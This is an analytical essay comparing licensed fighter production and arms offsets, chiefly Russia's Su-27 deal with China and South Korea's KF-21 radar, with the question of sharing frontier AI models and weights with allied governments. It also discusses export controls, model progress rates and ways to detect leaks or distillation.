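Russia began selling Su-27 fighters to China in the early 1990s, when its arms industry had lost most of its domestic orders and Western embargoes left China with few other suppliers. In 1996 Russia agreed to let the Shenyang Aircraft Corporation build 200 more under license, as the J-11. Saunders and Wiseman (2011), in *China's Quest for Advanced Military Aviation Technologies*, value the agreement at $2.7 billion. The Federation of American Scientists values it at $2.2 billion and lists $650 million for technical documents.

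The license barred China from exporting the aircraft and required it to buy the engines, radar and avionics (the aircraft's electronics) from Russia. But the head of the Sukhoi design bureau negotiated the deal without the Russian government's approval and then presented it as settled, knowing that President Yeltsin wanted a partnership with China and would not want to reverse it.

Shenyang had the drawings but at first could not build the aircraft properly. Its first two J-11s, assembled from complete Russian kits, were so badly made that Russian technicians had to rebuild them. The factory finished only five in its first three years. By 2002 it was working to a high standard, and the Russian supplier put fewer parts in each kit because Shenyang could make the others itself. By late 2004 China had received 105 kits, and Shenyang had delivered 95 aircraft to the air force, less than half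 the planned number.

Russia never delivered the remaining 95 kits. Saunders and Wiseman write that Russia canceled them after discovering that China was developing its own version, the J-11B, with Chinese engines, radar and avionics. But according to The National Interest's *China Stole This Fighter From Russia*, China canceled the order. Chinese officials said the Su-27 no longer met the air force's needs. This was partly true, because the air force wanted to use precision-guided weapons, but it was still flying many much older fighters.

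The J-11B's airframe is nearly identical to the Su-27's. *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano 2019) reports that China maintained it was a new aircraft, with better avionics and weapons and more composite materials. Sources in the Chinese arms industry said that about 90 percent of its parts and subsystems were Chinese designs. That figure may be too high. Russian police have arrested Chinese citizens several times since 2008 for trying to smuggle Su-27 spare parts across the border, although China also needed parts for the Su-27s it had bought complete.

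Fifteen years after the license, China still could not make a good enough engine and was importing Russian AL-31Fs for both the J-11 and another new fighter, the J-10. Its own WS-10A came close to the Russian engine's performance but took twice as long to build up the same thrust, a delay that could kill a pilot who had to restart the engine in flight. In 2009 the head of China's state aviation company called the engine's quality unsatisfactory. The WS-10 is now in widespread frontline service, according to FlightGlobal, so China's dependence on Russian engines was not permanent.

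Russia had withheld the engine, radar and avionics, yet China equipped the J-11B with its own radar and avionics. The difficulty of making a jet engine protected Russia more than the list of excluded parts did. A supplier gains little time by withholding something the recipient could soon make anyway.

### How Russia responded

Russia officially declared the J-11B a copy in April 2008 and threatened legal action. Russia and China signed an agreement on intellectual property that year, and a Russian law of April 2011 required buyers of Russian weapons to respect Russian intellectual property, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks the arms trade (*China's Energy and Security Relations with Russia*, 2011).

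By then it was hard to establish what belonged to Russia. Mikhail Dmitriev, who ran the Russian agency for military cooperation, admitted in 2011 that Russia had kept poor records and had given away hardware and technology. He said the weapons China had since developed from them were no longer Russian. The United States and Japan had similar trouble agreeing on which FS-X technology was American, even though they had written rules for deciding.

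Russia also became more careful about what it shared. Saunders and Wiseman report that from 2006 it refused any substantial new agreement to transfer military aviation technology to China. But it kept selling China engines and air defense missiles, and in late 2010 it offered the Su-35, a more advanced fighter. China had bought nearly 40 percent of Russia's arms exports between 1991 and 2010, so a complete break would have been expensive.

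The engines could have given Russia more leverage than it used. China needs Russian permission to re-export the Russian RD-93 engine in its JF-17 fighter. In 2010 the head of the MiG and Sukhoi design bureaus asked Russia's arms export agency to stop supplying RD-93s for the JF-17, because the fighter competed with the Russian MiG-29. Later that year Russia and China reportedly agreed on a deal for more engines.

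Russia was still complaining about copying in 2019. The state news agency TASS quoted an official of the state corporation Rostec as saying there had been more than 500 cases of unauthorized copying abroad in 17 years, including Chinese copies of engines and Sukhoi aircraft. The official did not say how many cases began with a license, so the count does not show whether licensing is riskier than selling finished weapons.

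Russia's larger loss was China as a customer. China's arms imports fell by 72 percent between 2016–20 and 2021–25, according to *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026). The Korea Times (2026) reports that China dropped out of the ten largest arms importers for the first time since the early 1990s and is replacing Russian equipment, including aircraft engines, with its own.

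China also competes with Russia to sell combat aircraft. At the end of 2025, foreign customers had ordered or chosen 90 Chinese combat aircraft and at least 68 Russian ones. The war in Ukraine explains part of this, because Russia needs more of its own weapons. The license's ban on exports did hold for years. When Saunders and Wiseman wrote in 2011, China had not exported any version of the J-11 or shown interest in doing so.

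### South Korea and the radar it could not have

South Korea learned from its American supplier with the supplier's consent. Under its F-16 contract, Korean workers first assembled American kits and later manufactured the aircraft. The Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security) recorded a very large jump in technology transfers to South Korea in 1996. Lockheed Martin later helped the country develop the T-50, a supersonic trainer. But the T-50 contained protected American technology, so South Korea needed American approval to export it or even to fit it with a European radar, according to Defense News' *Tech Transfer Hobbles South Korea's Fighter Program* (2015).

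South Korea wanted technology for its next fighter, the KF-21 (originally the KF-X), as an offset for buying 40 F-35s. Lockheed Martin offered 21 technologies and agreed to ask the US government about four more. The most important of the four was an AESA radar, which steers its beam electronically and can follow many targets at once. The others were a targeting pod, an infrared system for finding aircraft, and a radio jammer.

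In April 2015 South Korea learned that the United States had refused to transfer all four technologies. *Seoul Debates Best Strategy To Acquire AESA Radar* (Defense News, 2015) reports that American officials cited the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. Lockheed Martin said it had always made clear that the transfer depended on the U.S. government, and that no F-35 customer had received the radar technology. A member of South Korea's ruling party complained that the country had bought the F-35 for its technology and "now we have nothing". That was an exaggeration, since the offset still included the other 21 technologies. But South Korea had turned down the Eurofighter, which came with a promise of more generous transfers.

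South Korea then made the radar itself, with some foreign help. The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Systems Rolls Out First AESA Radar for KF-21* reports that Hanwha Systems completed a prototype in 2020, four years after the project began. The company unveiled the first production radar in August 2025, the year South Korea had originally planned to start building the fighter, and is due to supply 40 by 2028. Air Recognition's *South Korea unveils AESA radar prototype for homegrown KF-X fighter project* reports that the Israeli company Elta gave technical support on the transmitting and receiving equipment. South Korea said it would develop the software itself.

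The refusal kept the American design secret. It also gave an Israeli company work that might have gone to an American one, and left South Korea with a radar that Washington probably has less say over. Hanwha says it has already exported aircraft radar of this kind and hopes to sell it for light fighters and drones. But the KF-21 is not a clean test of refusal, because the United States was offering other technology for the same aircraft.

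In 2021–25 South Korea was the world's ninth-largest arms exporter. It supplied 47 percent of Poland's arms imports, slightly more than the United States did, and 42 percent of the Philippines'. At the end of 2025 its customers had ordered or chosen 88 combat aircraft, 820 tanks and similar vehicles, and more than 1,100 artillery pieces. Building F-16s cannot directly explain the tanks and artillery, though it may have helped train engineers and managers.

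George and colleagues also give figures for three other countries that have built foreign fighters under license.

| Country | Share of world arms exports, 2021–25 | Change since 2016–20 | Largest foreign supplier, with its share of the country's arms imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.6% | +11% | Russia, 66% |
| South Korea | 3.0% | +24% | United States, 93% |
| Turkey | 1.8% | +122% | Germany, 31% |
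| Japan | Not among the 25 largest exporters | Not listed | United States, 95% |

Japan is the exception, because it has not become a major arms exporter despite having more experience with American fighters than South Korea did. GAO's *U.S. Military Aircraft Coproduction With Japan* (1989) found that building F-15s had expanded the country's production capacity, technology base and aircraft workforce. Japanese governments restricted arms exports for decades, which is a more likely explanation than a lack of skill. A supplier that fears a competitor should therefore consider what the recipient wants to sell as well as what it can make.

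South Korea competes with the United States for arms sales and still buys almost all its imported weapons there, although it bought 54 percent less in 2021–25 than in the previous five years. An American company that loses a Polish contract to a South Korean one may resent the competition, but the alliance has survived it. China's independence was more serious for Russia, which had reason to worry that China might become a strategic rival.

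### Why many transfers leave little behind

The J-11B and the KF-21 are unusual successes from the recipient's point of view. Cheung and colleagues explain such successes partly by absorptive capacity, a country's ability to recognize, assimilate and use outside knowledge. A country with experienced engineers, good factories and money for research can learn more from the same drawings than one without them.

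The hardest thing to absorb is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but can't fully write down. A worker can get the shape of a turbine blade from a drawing, but not the ability to notice that a batch of metal is cooling too fast. People learn such skills by doing the work many times, preferably beside someone who already has them.

China acquired the Spey, a British jet engine, from Rolls-Royce in the 1970s. A factory in Xi'an was to build a few engines, partly from British kits, and learn to copy them. The Chinese managers thought that taking some samples apart would be enough. They kept the Rolls-Royce experts out of the workshops and visited them in their hotels to ask questions. The British advisers were baffled, and warned that only serial production would teach the factory how to make the engine. China did not start serial production of its own version until the late 2000s.

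Shenyang, by contrast, assembled 95 J-11s and let Russian technicians correct its mistakes. By then China also had more money and had begun to invest in training and research to make use of what it imported. Its earlier engine programs had been poorly funded. For example, it spent only 150 million yuan over 20 years developing the engine for its main fighters of the 1960s and 1970s, about 5 percent of what a comparable Western program cost.

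Many offsets don't come close to meeting these conditions. The Bureau of Export Administration collected reports from 34 American companies on 2,277 offset transactions between 1993 and 1996. By value, 58 percent were indirect. The companies reported what each transaction was worth but not what anyone learned from it, so the data don't show how much capability offsets create. They do suggest that much of the money went to transactions that would not have taught anyone to build a weapon.

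In *Arms Trade and Economic Development* (2004), the economists Jurgen Brauer and Paul Dunne brought together case studies of offsets in countries at different levels of development, and concluded that offsets had seldom brought significant new technology, even to arms industries. Case studies can follow a program over many years, but they can't show how the same industry would have developed without the offset.

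Civil aviation is a more hopeful example, where shared technology has spread, but slowly. Boeing has bought parts from Chinese factories for decades, often in return for aircraft orders, and has trained Chinese staff since 1993. About a third of Boeing aircraft in service worldwide contain major parts made in China. Cheung and colleagues credit offsets and joint ventures with much of the technology that China's aircraft industry acquired. Yet making parts did not teach China everything about designing a competitive airliner. When its own airliner, the C919, first flew in 2017, its technology was 10 to 15 years behind that of the latest Boeing and Airbus equivalents.

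Even if the average recipient does not become a competitor, licensing is still risky because a supplier loses its lead to the few that do. The recipients most likely to become competitors have engineers who can learn the technology, governments willing to fund years of failed attempts, and a strong reason to stop depending on the supplier. Several of America's closest allies meet these conditions in AI.

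### Model weights need less skill to use

Shenyang needed about five years to build Su-27s well. A state with suitable computers and competent engineers could have a frontier model running within days or weeks of receiving its weights. The need for tacit knowledge therefore protects an AI supplier much less than it protected Russia or Rolls-Royce.

Sharing a model's weights without the know-how to train one still protects the next model. After the Soviet Union withdrew its help in 1960, China spent decades producing large numbers of fighters based on Soviet designs from the 1950s, because it could copy and adjust those designs but not replace them. A state that holds weights but cannot train a frontier model would be in the same position, and its model would become outdated much faster than a fighter. The comparison is imperfect because a strong model, unlike a fighter, can help engineers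 trying to build its successor by writing code and suggesting experiments.

Weights are also useless without chips to run them on. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that American export controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term by making large amounts of computing power harder to get. An allied government with few chips could likewise receive a powerful model's weights but be unable to offer the model to every hospital.

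How much protection this gives depends on the use. A national service for millions of people needs many chips, but a small team looking for flaws in another country's software needs far fewer and may worry the supplier most. Developers are also learning to run models on less hardware. Many Chinese models activate only part of the network for each piece of text, and some store their weights in less precise numbers, which saves memory but somewhat reduces quality.

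Withholding chips from China has encouraged it to make its own, as withholding radar technology encouraged South Korea. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's market for AI chips before 2023. By 2025 Chinese companies had nearly 41 percent, and Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest chips in 2026. Chan thinks that American controls pushed Chinese policymakers to pursue a complete domestic supply chain. Huawei's chips are still well behind Nvidia's, and Chinese factories cannot buy the best chipmaking machines. China has therefore not yet matched Hanwha's success with the radar, though its leaders now have the same motive and much more money.

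Chan also estimated that the best Chinese models trailed the American frontier by "several months or more". This is an expert's judgment, not a measurement, and the gap probably differs between tasks. Many of these Chinese models have open weights, so an ally that cannot get an American model today can expect to download a similar one fairly soon. Developers from Japan to Africa already build on models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, mainly because they are good and cost little or nothing.

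An ally that switched to Chinese models would lose some performance and some safety, since tests by the Commerce Department's AI center and others found those models easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards. Refusing to share a model risks these losses in exchange for a delay of some months, which may still be worthwhile if the model is dangerous and defenders can use the time to repair their software.

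### AI progress and the length of an arms agreement

The value of a few months depends on how fast models improve. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 20, 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

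At that rate, a model six months behind the frontier would have a time horizon about a third as long. By that measure, arms procedures look very slow.

| Arms procedure | Length | Doublings at 3.6 months each | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for an exception to disclosure policy | 10 days | 0.1 | About 7% |
| Slowest search for a precedent in a release review | 1 year | 3.3 | About 10 times |
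| Average offset term, 1993–96 | 87 months | 24 | About 19 million times |

The last row is an illustration, not a forecast. It would turn 27 hours into roughly 250,000 years of full-time work, and the trend would have changed or the measure would have lost its meaning long before then. METR's tasks are also mostly software, so the figures are weak evidence of how quickly a model becomes more useful to a hospital. But nobody can write a schedule for AI comparable to a 1990s offset agreement, which could name a technology that would still be useful when delivered seven years later.

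The middle row is more relevant to governments now. If officials took a year to approve an ally's access to a particular model, the delay would amount to a refusal, even if they all favored approval. By then the model would have about a tenth of the frontier's time horizon, and open-weight models might have overtaken it.

Fast progress in AI is also a reason to let some restrictions expire. Permanent clauses, like those in American arms licenses, make sense for a fighter that will fly for decades, but the supplier of a model could agree to drop its limits on retransfer once freely available models match it on the abilities that caused concern. The ally would have fewer old rules to track, and the supplier would lose almost nothing.

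### How to tell whether allied access was the cause

Even with hindsight, nobody can say exactly how much of China's J-11B fighter came from its license to produce the Su-27. China also recruited hundreds of Russian defense scientists and engineers, bought a prototype of the related Su-33 from Ukraine, and stole technical information from several countries. Similarly, if a rival's AI improves after allies gain access to an American model, people will blame the allies, but the improvement may have come from other sources.

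For AI, the most direct evidence of spread would come from marking the answers a provider gives to one ally's accounts. The provider could add harmless peculiarities, such as an unusual choice of example, and then look for them in rival models. It should tell the ally's government that it is doing this, because allies fear secret changes to answers. Finding the same peculiarities in a Chinese model would be strong evidence that the answers had reached its developer. Investigators would still need access logs to judge whether someone in the allied country had passed them on or a thief had taken them.

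Timing could help identify a leak that leaves no trace. Suppose 20 allied agencies begin using a restricted model to find software flaws, and a rival's model becomes much better at the same work over the next six months. That would be suspicious only if the rival's model had been improving more slowly before, and if it did not improve just as much at tasks the agencies never gave the restricted model. Investigators would also have to check what American customers were doing at the time, because the restricted model's answers could leak just as easily through them.

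A laboratory that made an advance independently can usually explain it, and others can repeat the work without using the outputs of American models. The published methods that Chan credits to Chinese laboratories are evidence of independent development. A sudden gain that a laboratory cannot explain would be more consistent with distillation or theft, though companies also keep their own discoveries secret.

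Access might instead strengthen an ally's own AI industry, as licensed production strengthened South Korea's aircraft industry. Washington could test this by using a waiting list to give similar countries access six months apart. If the first group's developers made faster progress during those months with no more chips than the second group's, access would be the likely reason. Simply comparing countries with and without access would exaggerate the effect if Washington chose the countries with the best researchers, who would have made faster progress anyway.

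Nobody has publicly traced any of the known distillation campaigns to an ally with approved access. This is only weak reassurance, because few allies have had restricted models for more than a few months, and Shenyang had worked on the J-11 for about five years before China began developing its own version.
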